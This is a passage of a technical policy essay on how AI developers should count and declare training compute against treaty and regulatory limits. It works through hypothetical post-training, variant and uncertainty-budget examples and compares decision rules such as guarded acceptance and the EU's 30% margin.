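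These shares cover more than reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how the company first continued pre-training on a large dataset of code, then used reinforcement learning. The largest AI companies rarely publish a breakdown, so it is unclear how typical Cursor is. But if training after the base model accounts for 85% of the total, a base model of only 1.5×10^24 FLOP would lead to a finished model at the limit of 10^25 FLOP, so a reviewer can't infer the total from the base model's compute alone.

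### Variants and continual updates

Developers often train several variants from one base model, for example one for conversation and one for programming. Training the hypothetical model took 8.2×10^24 FLOP before post-training. Suppose the developer then makes two variants, using another 0.9×10^24 FLOP on each. If it counts only the work that led to each variant, each has a total of 9.1×10^24 FLOP. If it counts the base and both variants together, the total is 10.0×10^24 FLOP, exactly the limit.

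The European Commission's guidelines support either reading. They treat everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, which suggests a single total. But they also define that total by what contributed to the model's capabilities, and training the programming variant contributes nothing to the conversation variant. Counting along each variant's own history seems better, because otherwise a model could become unlawful through work that never touched it. The base then counts in full for every variant. (Denain and Wu count a shared base only once, which is right for a company's total spending but wrong for a limit on each model.)

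Continual updates make it unclear when to stop counting training compute. If the hypothetical developer kept training its model after release, using 0.1×10^24 FLOP a month, it would reach the limit in nine months. The Commission tells providers below the threshold to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. However, the recital in the AI Act that explains cumulative compute covers only activities "prior to deployment". A provider could argue that training after release doesn't count, or that each new version is a new deployment, so all training before it counts.

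A treaty could avoid this dispute by requiring a running total. Each declaration would name a version and a date, and each update would add its compute to the previous total. The rule would also have to cover answers that the model wrote for customers and the developer later used for training. The model would have generated these answers anyway, but the compute this took probably counts under the Commission's rule on private synthetic data.

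### When another developer modifies the model

Composer 2 is an example of a model whose training records may be split among several companies. Moonshot trained the base model, and Cursor continued the training. Cursor used a reinforcement learning and inference platform hosted by a third company, Fireworks AI, according to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026). To declare a total, Cursor would need information from Moonshot and Fireworks AI.

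Draft and existing rules treat later training very differently. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the Californian law.

| | What it compares | Consequence | 0.9×10^24 FLOP of post-training on the hypothetical base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | each post-training run with 10^23 FLOP | ban | nine times the limit, if it was one run |
| European Commission | a modifier's compute with a third of the original model's | modifier takes on a provider's duties | 11% of the original, so no new provider |
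| SB 53 | original training plus all later training with 10^26 FLOP | model counts as a "frontier model" | adds to a total far below the threshold |

The MIRI draft bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, although Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that this limit is meant for models that predate the agreement. A new model with 0.7×10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 0.2×10^24 of reinforcement learning would be under the draft's general limit of 10^24 but still unlawful on a literal reading. The draft's definition of pre-training also includes reinforcement learning that comes before any specialization, so a developer could try to escape the lower limit by changing the order of the stages. Because the draft doesn't specify when to add up successive runs, a developer might also stay under the limit by splitting its post-training into monthly updates.

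**The EU's one-third rule** determines who has legal duties and doesn't change the model's total compute. The rule is only an indicative criterion for a significant change in the model. By Cursor's figures, both Composer models are far above one third. But a second developer could add 3.0×10^24 FLOP to the hypothetical model, just under a third of its original 9.1×10^24. The total would then be 12.1×10^24, above the 10^25 threshold, but the change wouldn't meet the criterion. The original provider's version would still be below the threshold, and the second developer wouldn't count as a provider, so it is unclear who would have to notify the Commission.

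The result also depends on what the modifier knows. If it can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk level, a third of that threshold is 0.03×10^24 FLOP, about 90 times less than the modifier could add to the hypothetical model if it knew the total. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the original model's compute, but the original developer has no such reason to share it.

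SB 53 adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original training run. But it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". If one company trained a base model with 8×10^25 FLOP and another added 3×10^25, the result would be a frontier model at 1.1×10^26, but neither company would have used more than 10^26 itself. A court might decide that the second company's total includes the base model's compute, since the law counts that compute toward the model's total. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, so it could propose clearer wording.

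For a treaty limit on models, SB 53's method of totaling compute seems best, provided it applies no matter who did each part of the training. The developer whose training takes the model over the limit would be responsible. For this to work, anyone who supplies a base model would have to disclose its compute total and the uncertainty in that total, at least to the treaty body in confidence.

### Counting rollouts once

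A declaration can count the same rollouts twice. Suppose the reinforcement learning team reports the 3 trillion generated tokens, and the data team later selects the best rollouts for supervised fine-tuning and reports the same generation again as synthetic data. This would add 0.36×10^24 FLOP that the chips never performed, which is two fifths of the gap to the limit. If each team instead assumes that the other has reported the rollouts, the declaration is too low by the same amount.

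Compute used to generate text should be counted once, when the text is generated, and compute used for training should be counted every time the model trains on that text. If each generation job had an identifier that stayed with its output, the developer could check both.

Labelling a model's outputs as data rather than as part of training can lower the declared compute, even without double counting. Erben and colleagues count the compute for generating outputs within a reinforcement learning loop, because those outputs depend on the model's current state. But in their analysis of Tülu 405B, they treat the model's own answers to a fixed set of prompts as reusable data and leave out the compute for generating them. A developer could therefore generate rollouts in a few large batches, call them a dataset and declare 0.36×10^24 FLOP less. The Commission's rule removes most of the incentive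 to do this, because it also counts the compute for generating private synthetic data.

### The post-training line of the example

The hypothetical developer assigns the 0.9×10^24 FLOP a standard uncertainty of 20%.

| Source of doubt (hypothetical) | Size of the doubt | Standard uncertainty, as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a rollout | ±25%, flat range | 14% |
| Share of generated tokens used for training | 40–60%, flat range | 7% |
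| Prompts, tool output, attention and interrupted rollouts | ±20%, flat range | 12% |
| **Combined** | | **20%** |

The log records the number of rollouts but gives their length only for some weeks, and rollouts grew longer as training went on. An error in the average length affects both generation and updates, so it applies to the whole line. An error in the share of rollouts used for training affects only the updates, which make up 60% of the line.

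The last entry covers both undercounting and overcounting. The sum leaves out prompts, tool output and attention, but it counts rollouts that the system cut short as if they had reached full length. The engineers think the two errors are similar in size, though they haven't measured either.

In absolute terms, the uncertainty for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is 0.18×10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the gap to the limit. This is close to the 0.23×10^24 FLOP for pre-training, even though pre-training accounts for more than eight times as much compute. Counting tokens automatically, as is done for synthetic data, would remove much of this uncertainty.

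## Combining the components into one interval

The hypothetical declaration now has four lines, each with an estimate and a standard uncertainty. The estimates add up to 9.1×10^24 FLOP, but the uncertainties combine differently, because an overestimate in one line may offset an underestimate in another. How much these errors cancel depends on whether they share causes. For the same total, the upper bound can be 9.7, 10.2 or 10.5×10^24 FLOP, depending on these shared causes and on how the developer estimated pre-training compute. Only the first is below the limit of 10^25 FLOP.

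### Sums and products

The GUM, the uncertainty guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008), gives two simple rules for independent errors. For a sum, absolute variances add. A variance is the square of a standard uncertainty, so

u(total)² = u(A)² + u(B)² + …

where each u is in FLOP. If two lines have uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.4×10^24 FLOP, their sum has an uncertainty of 0.5×10^24, not 0.7×10^24. Squaring gives large entries most of the weight. With 0.4 and 0.1, the result is 0.41, so the smaller uncertainty hardly matters.

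The relative variance of a product is approximately the sum of the relative variances of its factors. If one factor is too high by a fraction a and another by a fraction b, the product is too high by a + b + ab, and the last term is negligible when both errors are small. Chip-hours known to 1.2% and a utilization known to 2.5% therefore give a product known to about 2.8%. The approximation remains close even for large errors. The synthetic-data line combines uncertainties of 29% and 28%, which gives 40%, or 41% with the neglected term included.

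When an input is squared in the formula, its percentage error roughly doubles in the result. For example, in a model of the usual shape and fixed depth, the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so a 1% error in the width becomes a 2% error in the parameter count.

Some lines mix sums and products, and for these the GUM allows a shortcut that needs only a spreadsheet. The developer changes one input by its standard uncertainty, recalculates the line and records the change in the result. In the reinforcement learning line, for example, the share of generated tokens used for training is 50%, with a standard uncertainty of 5.8 percentage points. Raising the share to 55.8% increases the line from 0.90×10^24 to 0.96×10^24 FLOP, so this input contributes an uncertainty of 0.06×10^24 FLOP, or 7% of the line. After doing the same for every input, the developer squares the changes,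 adds them and takes the square root to get the line's standard uncertainty.

### The budget with independent errors

The declared total is a sum, so the developer converts each line's percentage uncertainty into FLOP before squaring it. The percentages come from the records and guesses behind each line.

| Line (hypothetical) | Estimate, 10^24 FLOP | Relative uncertainty | Absolute uncertainty, 10^24 FLOP | Squared | Share of variance |
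|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.6 | 3% | 0.228 | 0.0520 | 43% |
| Repeated work | 0.2 | 50% | 0.100 | 0.0100 | 8% |
| Synthetic data | 0.4 | 40% | 0.160 | 0.0256 | 21% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.9 | 20% | 0.180 | 0.0324 | 27% |
| **Total** | **9.1** | **3.8%** | **0.346** | **0.1200** | |

The square root of 0.1200 is 0.346, so the standard uncertainty is 0.35×10^24 FLOP. For a limit, only the chance that the true value is higher than declared matters. On a bell curve, 5% of the values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is

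9.1 + 1.645 × 0.346 = 9.67, or about 9.7×10^24 FLOP

The more familiar two-sided 95% interval uses a coverage factor of about 2 and runs from 8.4×10^24 to 9.8×10^24 FLOP. It leaves only a 2.5% probability above the upper end, so a declaration has to state whether its 95% figure is one-sided or two-sided.

Pre-training contributes more variance than any other line, even though it has the smallest relative uncertainty. The other three lines make up 16% of the compute but 57% of the variance. If complete token logs removed the uncertainty in the synthetic-data and reinforcement learning lines, the bound would fall to 9.5×10^24. Perfect records of repeated work would lower it by only about 0.02×10^24.

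The 95% is approximate, because most of the uncertainties here come from judgement. JCGM avoids the term "confidence interval" for results like this one because its statistical definition requires all the uncertainties to come from repeated observations. Here, the 95% is a measure of how strongly the available information supports the bound. If all four uncertainties were a quarter larger, the bound would be 9.8×10^24, and they would have to be almost 60% larger for it to reach the limit.

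### Errors that several lines share

The calculation so far assumes that an error in one line reveals nothing about the errors in the others. When that is false, each pair of lines adds another term to the variance of the total:

2 × r × u(A) × u(B)

Here r is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1. When r is 0, the errors are uncorrelated and the term disappears. When r is +1, the errors always move together, so they don't cancel and the standard uncertainties simply add.

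The GUM illustrates this with ten resistors of 1,000 ohms each, connected in a row. A laboratory has calibrated all ten against the same reference resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. If the reference is off, all ten are off by the same amount, so the uncertainty of the row is 1 ohm. The formula for independent errors understates the uncertainty, giving 0.32 ohm.

Full correlation between the four lines of the declaration would give

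0.228 + 0.100 + 0.160 + 0.180 = 0.668

9.1 + 1.645 × 0.668 = 10.2×10^24 FLOP

The uncertainty almost doubles, and the bound is now above the limit. Pre-training still contributes the largest share, about a third of the 0.668. Intermediate cases are more realistic. If every pair of budget lines had the same correlation, the bound would reach the limit at a coefficient of about 0.55.

Correlation between lines usually comes from an input they share. The hypothetical developer uses the same count of 60 billion active parameters for pre-training, repeated work and reinforcement learning. If the count is 1% too low, all three lines are 1% too low.

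The GUM's remedy is to move the shared input from the separate lines into its own line. The parameter count has a standard uncertainty of 1.15% and affects 8.7×10^24 FLOP of the total, so its line is 0.10×10^24 FLOP. Removing it from the pre-training line lowers that line's uncertainty from 3.0% to 2.8%. Combining the five entries gives 0.351×10^24 FLOP, compared with 0.346×10^24 before. The difference is small because the developer knows the parameter count so well, and calculating it doesn't require guessing a correlation coefficient.

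A shared token log could matter more. If the same program logged the tokens for both synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and sometimes dropped long outputs, both lines would be too low. Full correlation between these two lines alone raises the standard uncertainty to 0.42×10^24 and the bound to 9.8×10^24.

A single utilization figure can have a similar effect. If the developer estimated all the lines from chip-hours using one assumed utilization that was uncertain by 10%, the total would also be uncertain by 10%, or 0.91×10^24 FLOP. Treating the lines as independent would give 0.77×10^24 FLOP. The difference is modest because pre-training accounts for most of the total. Correlation increases the combined uncertainty most when several lines have uncertainties of similar size, as in the example.

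Errors in different lines can have a common cause even when the lines share no input. The same engineers guessed the missing values in the three smaller lines, and people who underestimate one job may underestimate the others. A separate line can't represent this shared tendency neatly. A correlation of 0.5 among those three lines would raise the bound to 9.8×10^24.

Errors in two components can also be negatively correlated. Suppose the developer knows how many training steps the chips carried out, but not how many of them were repeats. Any step wrongly listed as a repeat is then missing from the pre-training count. If the counting rule includes both repeats and pre-training, these errors cancel in the total, so uncertainty about the split should not add to the budget.

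Full correlation seems implausible for the hypothetical developer, because most of the uncertainty comes from separate gaps in the records. A bound of 9.7 or 9.8×10^24 is therefore easier to defend than 10.2×10^24. But the developer has to justify this for each line of the budget, because the choice of formula can move the bound across the limit.

### Pre-training estimated from hardware

The developer could instead estimate pre-training and repeated work together from chip-hours and utilization, which gives 7.8×10^24 FLOP and leaves the declared total at 9.1×10^24. Suppose only fragments of the utilization log survive, and the engineers can narrow the average only to between 33% and 47%. If all values in that range are treated as equally likely, the relative standard uncertainty is 10.1%. Combining this with the 1.2% uncertainty in chip-hours gives 10.2%, or 0.79×10^24 FLOP.

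| Line (hypothetical) | Absolute uncertainty, 10^24 FLOP | Squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and repeated work, from hardware | 0.79 | 0.630 | 92% |
| Synthetic data | 0.16 | 0.026 | 4% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 0.032 | 5% |
| **Total** | **0.83** | **0.688** | |

The bound is (9.1 + 1.645 × 0.83) × 10^24 = 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if better token logs removed all of the uncertainty in the smaller lines, the bound would only fall to 10.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

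The hardware method is this imprecise because a utilization log is missing. With complete logs, the uncertainty of the line would be about 3.7%, including the uncertainty in operations per token, and the bound would be 9.7×10^24, the same as with the architecture-based estimate. The missing log therefore adds 0.8×10^24 to the bound.

### Skewed inputs and simulation

The rule for sums gives the correct standard uncertainty whatever the shape of the individual distributions. The developer assumes a bell curve only in the last step, when multiplying by 1.645. This assumption usually works because the sum of several independent errors of similar size approximately follows a bell curve, even if the individual errors don't.

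It works less well when one line of the budget dominates and has a different shape. In the hardware-based budget, almost all of the uncertainty comes from a flat range, which has no tails. Accounting for this lowers the bound only slightly, from 10.5×10^24 to about 10.4×10^24 FLOP, which is still over the limit.

Skewed inputs can cause larger problems. Compute can't be negative, but a bell curve with a mean of 0.2×10^24 and a standard deviation of 0.1×10^24 gives the repeated work a 2% chance of being below zero. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, has no negative values and a longer tail on the high side. It suits an input known to within a factor ("0.4, give or take a factor of two") or one that is the product of several uncertain numbers. If the developer knows only a lower and an upper limit, a flat range is still the better choice.

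For a lognormal input with mean m and standard uncertainty s, the logarithm has

variance = ln(1 + s²/m²)

mean = ln(m) − variance/2

In the architecture-based budget, replacing the normal distributions for the three smaller lines with lognormal ones raises the bound only from 9.67 to about 9.69×10^24 FLOP. Skewness matters much more if the generation records are missing. Suppose the engineers' median estimate for synthetic data is still 0.4×10^24, but the true figure has a 95% probability of being within a factor of four of it. High values pull the mean up to 0.51×10^24, with a standard deviation of 0.41×10^24. The developer should add the mean to the total, because the medians of skewed quantities don't add up to the median of their total. The declared figure would rise from 9.1 to 9.2×10^24.

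For such cases, JCGM has published a supplement on simulation, *Propagation of distributions using a Monte Carlo method* (JCGM, 2008). A Monte Carlo method replaces the error formulas with a large number of random trials. Adapted to a compute declaration, the procedure is as follows:

1. Write down the formula for the total, including every input and every correction that matters.
2. Give each input a distribution, such as a flat range for known limits, a bell curve for a measured average or a lognormal distribution for a positive quantity known to within a factor.
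3. Identify inputs that appear in several lines, such as the parameter count, so that each trial uses one value for all of them. For other related inputs, specify a joint distribution.
4. Choose the number of trials, for example one million.
5. In each trial, draw a random value for every input and calculate the total. One trial might give 7.80 for pre-training, 0.12 for repeated work, 0.55 for synthetic data and 0.84 for reinforcement learning, which add up to 9.31.
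6. Take the average of all the totals as the estimate and their standard deviation as the standard uncertainty.
7. Sort the totals. The value that 95% of them do not exceed is the one-sided upper bound.

In the case with missing generation records, this procedure and the simple formula both put the 95% bound at about 10.1×10^24 FLOP. But the 99% bound is about 10.9×10^24 with the lognormal distribution and only 10.4×10^24 if the developer assumes a bell curve for the total. There would therefore be more reason to require simulations under a treaty with a 99% standard than under one with a 95% standard.

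JCGM keeps the simple formulas as the main method wherever they demonstrably work. It recommends simulation when inputs are skewed, when the formula is strongly non-linear, or when an uncertainty is about as large as the estimate itself. Simulation also handles shared inputs without correlation coefficients. A million trials reduce the random error of the simulated average to a thousandth of the standard uncertainty, but they don't make the input distributions more reliable, and those may be based on one engineer's memory.

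### Two estimates of the same run

A developer with both an architecture-based and a hardware-based estimate must decide how to use them. Erben and colleagues compared the two kinds of estimate for 23 models and found an average ratio of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also report an R² of 0.897, so a linear fit to one set of estimates accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other.

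The R² is not very informative near a limit. It can be high just because the largest models took far more compute than the smallest. If it was calculated on logarithms, and the models' compute had a standard deviation of a factor of ten, an R² of 0.897 would still leave a typical scatter of about a factor of two around the line. R² also measures how closely the data fit the line, not how closely the two estimates agree, so it would be 1 even if one method always gave exactly twice the other.

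In their calculation, Erben and colleagues treat 1.4 as the average ratio of the higher estimate to the lower, so no ratio can be below 1. A standard deviation of 0.68 then requires most of the gaps to be small and a few to be large, with at least one pair differing by a factor of about 2.5 or more. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding, which they also cite, that the two methods differ by a factor of two at most.

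The comparison is weak evidence of how accurately a developer could measure its own run, because it rests on public information and outsiders often have to assume a utilization. Epoch AI can label an estimate "Confident", meaning a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction, even when the utilization is assumed. Part of the 1.4 therefore probably comes from what outsiders don't know. But some of the pairs may also agree too closely, because a published utilization is often calculated from the same parameter count as the architecture-based estimate.

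Using the typical ratio of 1.4 between the two methods as a measure of a developer's own error would make the budget useless. If the methods had independent errors of equal size, that ratio would imply an uncertainty of about 30% in each. For the hypothetical pre-training line, that is 2.3×10^24 FLOP, two and a half times the gap to the limit.

#### The geometric mean

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare their geometric mean with the threshold. On a logarithmic scale, this mean lies halfway between the two estimates, but using it does not necessarily halve the error.

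If the errors of the two estimates are equally large and have a correlation of r, averaging the estimates multiplies the uncertainty by √((1 + r)/2). This factor is 0.71 for independent errors and 0.95 at a correlation of 0.8. At full correlation it is 1, so averaging does not reduce the uncertainty.

Equal weights can even make the combined estimate more uncertain than the better estimate alone. If an architecture-based estimate for pre-training and repeated work is 7.8×10^24 FLOP, with an uncertainty of 0.25×10^24, and a hardware-based estimate is 8.6×10^24, with an uncertainty of about 10%, their geometric mean is 8.2×10^24. Its uncertainty is about 0.42×10^24 if the errors are independent, which is larger than that of the architecture-based estimate. Averaging two independent estimates equally helps only if the poorer one is less than √3 (about 1.7) times as uncertain as the better one.

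The rule also lets developers lower their declared total without falsifying the better estimate. Suppose a developer's correct figure for pre-training and repeated work is 9.6×10^24 FLOP, and the other two lines bring its total to 10.9×10^24. If it can produce a hardware-based estimate that is 18% lower, the geometric mean is 8.7×10^24 and the total falls to the limit.

#### Weighting by precision

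A better average gives each estimate a weight proportional to 1/u², where u is its standard uncertainty. In the example with 7.8×10^24 and 8.6×10^24 FLOP, the architecture-based estimate gets 91% of the weight and the hardware-based one 9%. The result is 7.9×10^24 FLOP with an uncertainty of 0.24×10^24, slightly smaller than that of either estimate alone. *Please Report Your Compute* also supports unequal weights, since it describes the architecture-based method as generally more accurate, based on experience.

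These weights are valid only if the errors are independent, which is often not the case for this pair. A hardware-based estimate that relies on model FLOP utilization (MFU) repeats the architecture-based estimate and adds errors from timing and chip-hours, so it should get no weight.

Precision weighting also rewards overconfidence, because a developer that prefers its lower estimate can give it more weight by claiming a smaller uncertainty for it. The weights are therefore only as trustworthy as the uncertainty budget behind each estimate.

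#### Investigating the gap

Before averaging the two estimates, the developer should check whether the gap between them is larger than their uncertainties can explain. If the errors are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. If they are positively correlated, the variance is smaller because shared errors cancel. With a hardware-based uncertainty of 10%, a gap of 0.8×10^24 FLOP is about one standard deviation and needs no further explanation. With good logs, the standard uncertainty of the difference is only about 0.33×10^24 FLOP, so the same gap is 2.4 standard deviations, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

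In that case, one of the estimates is probably wrong. The engineers might find that the chip-hours came from invoices that included 512 spare chips, which added about 6%, and that they had counted an idle day in the chip-hours but not in the average utilization, which added almost 4%. Correcting both errors brings the hardware-based estimate from 8.6 back to 7.8×10^24. Taking the geometric mean instead would have kept half of the error and raised the declared total from 9.1 to 9.5×10^24.

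Erben and colleagues also want large differences investigated, but they suggest treating a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold may be reasonable for public estimates, but it's far too loose for a developer whose total is 9% below a limit. Their requirement to report both estimates is worth keeping, because a reviewer who sees only an average can't tell how far apart the two estimates were.

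When the engineers can't find the cause of the gap, the developer could treat it as a flat range from 7.8 to 8.6×10^24 FLOP, take the midpoint of 8.2×10^24, and add a separate line to the budget with a standard uncertainty of 0.23×10^24. The total would rise to 9.5×10^24, with an upper bound of 10.2×10^24. The midpoint is also an average, but the budget now includes the disagreement, and the developer has a strong incentive to explain it.

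## Deciding whether the limit was crossed

The hypothetical developer's best estimate is 9.1×10^24 FLOP. The upper bound is 9.7×10^24 with good records, but 10.5×10^24 if the developer has to estimate pre-training from a damaged utilization log. Whether the model is lawful depends on which of these numbers is compared with the treaty limit of 10^25.

### Three decision rules

Laboratories have the same problem when they test whether a product meets a specification. JCGM (2012) describes the usual solutions in *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment*, a companion to the GUM. Under a compute treaty, they would work as follows:

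- **Simple acceptance:** the treaty body accepts the model if the best estimate doesn't exceed the limit, and otherwise finds a breach.
- **Guarded acceptance:** the treaty body accepts the model only if the upper bound doesn't exceed the limit. The margin between the highest acceptable estimate and the limit is the guard band.
- **Guarded rejection:** the treaty body finds a breach only if the lower bound is above the limit.

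Each rule can lead to accepting an unlawful model or rejecting a lawful one. JCGM calls the probability of the first error the consumer's risk and the probability of the second the producer's risk. Here the producer is the developer, and the consumers are the people the treaty protects.

Simple acceptance, which JCGM also calls "shared risk", splits the risk between the two parties. If the estimate is exactly at the limit, either decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong. Laboratories therefore usually combine this rule with a cap on the uncertainty. For example, one rule for checking measuring instruments requires twice the standard uncertainty to be at most a third of the largest error the instrument is allowed to have.

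Guarded acceptance puts most of the risk on the developer, which has to prove that its model is under the limit. Guarded rejection puts most of it on the public, because the treaty body has to prove a breach. Police use guarded rejection for speeding tickets. In JCGM's example, a radar device has a standard uncertainty of 2%, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. If the speed limit is 100 km/h, they can issue one only for readings of about 107 km/h or more.

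Between the two guarded thresholds is an inconclusive zone, where neither side can prove its case.

### One declaration, two results

To find the probability that the true total exceeds the limit, the treaty body divides the gap by the standard uncertainty and looks up the result on a bell curve. With good records, the gap of 0.9×10^24 FLOP is 2.6 standard uncertainties, and the probability is about 0.5%. With the damaged log, the same gap is 1.1 standard uncertainties, and the probability is about 14%.

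| Hypothetical case, in 10^24 FLOP | Good records | Damaged log |
|---|---|---|
| Standard uncertainty | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Probability that the true total exceeds 10 | 0.5% | 14% |
| Highest estimate accepted, simple acceptance | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Highest estimate accepted, guarded acceptance | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Breach found above, guarded rejection | 10.6 | 11.4 |
| 9.1 under guarded acceptance | passes | fails |

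The guarded rows use one-sided 95% bounds, so the guard band is 1.645 times the standard uncertainty. ISO 14253-1, an international standard for product measurements, uses a wider guard band of two standard uncertainties by default, which keeps the risk of a wrong acceptance to at most 2.3%. The well-documented declaration passes that test and also a 99% test, which accepts estimates up to 9.2×10^24. It fails a 99.9% test, which accepts estimates only up to 8.9×10^24. The treaty therefore has to specify the confidence level as well as the rule.

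Guarded acceptance also rejects many lawful models. Suppose a model's true total is 9.1×10^24, but its developer can only estimate it. With good records, the estimate has about a 17% chance of exceeding 9.4×10^24 and failing. With the damaged log, it has a 71% chance of exceeding 8.6×10^24, the cutoff in that case. JCGM gives a similar example from resistor manufacturing, where 44% of the rejected parts meet the specification.

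A treaty could reduce the harm from such errors by using different rules for approval and penalties. The treaty body would approve a model only if the upper bound on its training compute was below the limit, and would penalize the developer only if the lower bound was above it. The declaration with the damaged log would then lead to neither approval nor a penalty, and the developer could look for better records while the model stayed on hold.

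This puts the burden of the inconclusive zone on the developer, which seems right for a ban because the developer keeps the records and decides how close to the limit to train. The treaty should require the developer to submit every new estimate it makes during this period. Otherwise it could recalculate the total several times and report only the lowest result.

One objection is that a small excess does little harm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that small differences in compute tend to go with small differences in performance, so a model at 10.1×10^24 is hardly more dangerous than one at 9.9×10^24.

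That is a good reason for mild penalties just above the limit, but a weaker one for a lenient rule, because developers would learn to use the tolerance. If the treaty body found a breach only above 11.4×10^24, that figure would become the limit in practice for developers with poor records.

### What the probabilities assume

Like the 95% bounds, the 0.5% and 14% aren't observed failure rates, and they depend on several assumptions.

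The calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. With the damaged log, using the flat range for utilization instead raises the probability from 14% to about 17%.

This calculation assumes that the standard uncertainty is right, and small probabilities are very sensitive to it. If all the uncertainties in the well-documented budget were a quarter larger, the 0.5% probability would rise to about 2%. If the errors in the budget's four lines were fully correlated, the probability would rise to 9%.

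**The budget is complete.** Like the budget itself, the probabilities don't cover an unsettled counting rule, a forgotten run or a false log.

JCGM's simple formula assumes that the measurement supplies nearly all the information about the total. A treaty body might also have audits of similar declarations. If those audits had found true totals that averaged 10.0×10^24, with a standard deviation of 0.5×10^24, combining this with the developer's estimate by Bayes' theorem would raise the 14% to 29%, and the 0.5% to 1.6%. Good records make the result depend less on such background information. This also helps with fairness, because a developer could reasonably object to a decision based on other companies' audits.

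### The EU's 30% margin

The European Commission lets providers use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission says in its guidelines that it allows this margin because precise figures are difficult to obtain, for example before training is complete.

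A provider whose estimate meets the threshold has to notify the Commission, even if the true total might be lower, because the 30% margin doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3×10^25. In JCGM's terms, this is simple acceptance with a loose cap on the uncertainty. The guidelines don't give a confidence level for the 30%, so it is unclear how often an estimate may be off by more than that.

This is a reasonable approach to a notification duty, because both kinds of error are fairly easy to correct. A provider that notifies unnecessarily can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, although it has to supply the evidence and its obligations continue in the meantime. The Commission can still designate a model just below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds. When it assesses a provider's arguments, it also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so being slightly above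 or below matters less. Providers also report compute to only two significant figures. Just above 10^25 FLOP, this means steps of 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the hypothetical developer's gap.

A ban has no such second route, and the 30% margin would weaken it. For the hypothetical declaration, the range is 6.4 to 11.8×10^24 FLOP. If every value in that range were equally likely, the model would have about a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit. A developer whose true total was almost 13×10^24 FLOP could also report just under 10×10^24 and still be within the margin.

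A guard band would make the rule safe but restrictive. To stay under the limit even at the edge of the margin, a developer could declare at most 7.7×10^24. The treaty body could be sure of a breach only from 14.3×10^24, almost twice as much, and declarations between the two values would be inconclusive. A ban needs a much smaller permitted uncertainty, which is realistic for a developer that knows in advance which logs to keep.

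### What each rule rewards

Under guarded rejection, a developer that exceeds the limit is less likely to be caught if its records are poor. For example, if a model's true total is 11×10^24 FLOP, the treaty body would find the breach about 89% of the time with good records, but only about 33% of the time with the damaged log. A developer that expected to exceed the limit would therefore have a reason to lose its logs and, if it had both a precise and an imprecise estimate, to submit the imprecise one.

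Under simple acceptance without a cap on uncertainty, the stated uncertainty doesn't affect the decision, so a developer gains nothing by measuring more precisely. Under guarded acceptance, good records raise the highest acceptable estimate from 8.6 to 9.4×10^24, which allows the developer about 9% more training. But developers can also gain by understating their uncertainty. By claiming an uncertainty of 0.20×10^24 instead of 0.35×10^24, a developer could raise its highest acceptable estimate to 9.7×10^24. Reviewers therefore have to check the uncertainty as carefully as the estimate.

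A strict rule is hardest on countries and companies that lack the engineers or software to measure utilization well, because they would have to stop training earlier than a large company with the same chips. The treaty body could offer them free counting tools and help setting up logs. Exempting them from the guard band seems worse, because other developers could then move their training to wherever the exemption applied.

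Developers far below the limit don't need precise measurements at all. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting AI models for national use, estimates 4.6×10^23 FLOP for the larger of its two main models. At 100% utilization, the chips would have done 7.1×10^23, still 14 times below the EU threshold. The estimate is about 2.2 times what an assumed utilization of 30% would have given, but the conclusion is the same. (The stages include continued pre-training, so the counting rule still has to settle whether the base model's compute belongs in the total.)

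Overseeing training runs below the prohibited level would also help. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires approval and monitoring starting at a hundredth of that level, so a developer near the ban would probably have had to keep good records from the start.

The Kyoto Protocol, which capped industrialized countries' greenhouse gas emissions, offers a precedent for penalizing poor records. Under a 2005 decision published by the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, expert reviewers could replace part of a country's emissions inventory if it was incomplete or didn't follow the agreed methods. The country first had a chance to correct the problem, and a compliance committee handled disputes. For emissions in years covered by the cap, reviewers multiplied their replacement figure by a factor between 1.02 and 1.37, depending on the uncertainty. The factors came from the 75th percentile of the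 likely range, so the adjusted figure would probably be too high. A compute treaty could also give developers a chance to correct their records and adjust only the faulty entry. But the 75th percentile would be too lenient, since the total with the damaged log would be 9.7×10^24 and the model would pass. A national inventory adds up many sources over several years, so some errors cancel out. A single training run has fewer components, one of which may account for most of the uncertainty, and a small error can decide whether the run is lawful.

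### Before and during training

Nuclear arms control has dealt with single events near a fixed limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited US and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither side could predict a test's yield exactly. Scowcroft, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1976), set out an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. Van der Vink and Paine report that people commonly call this understanding the "whoops" clause.

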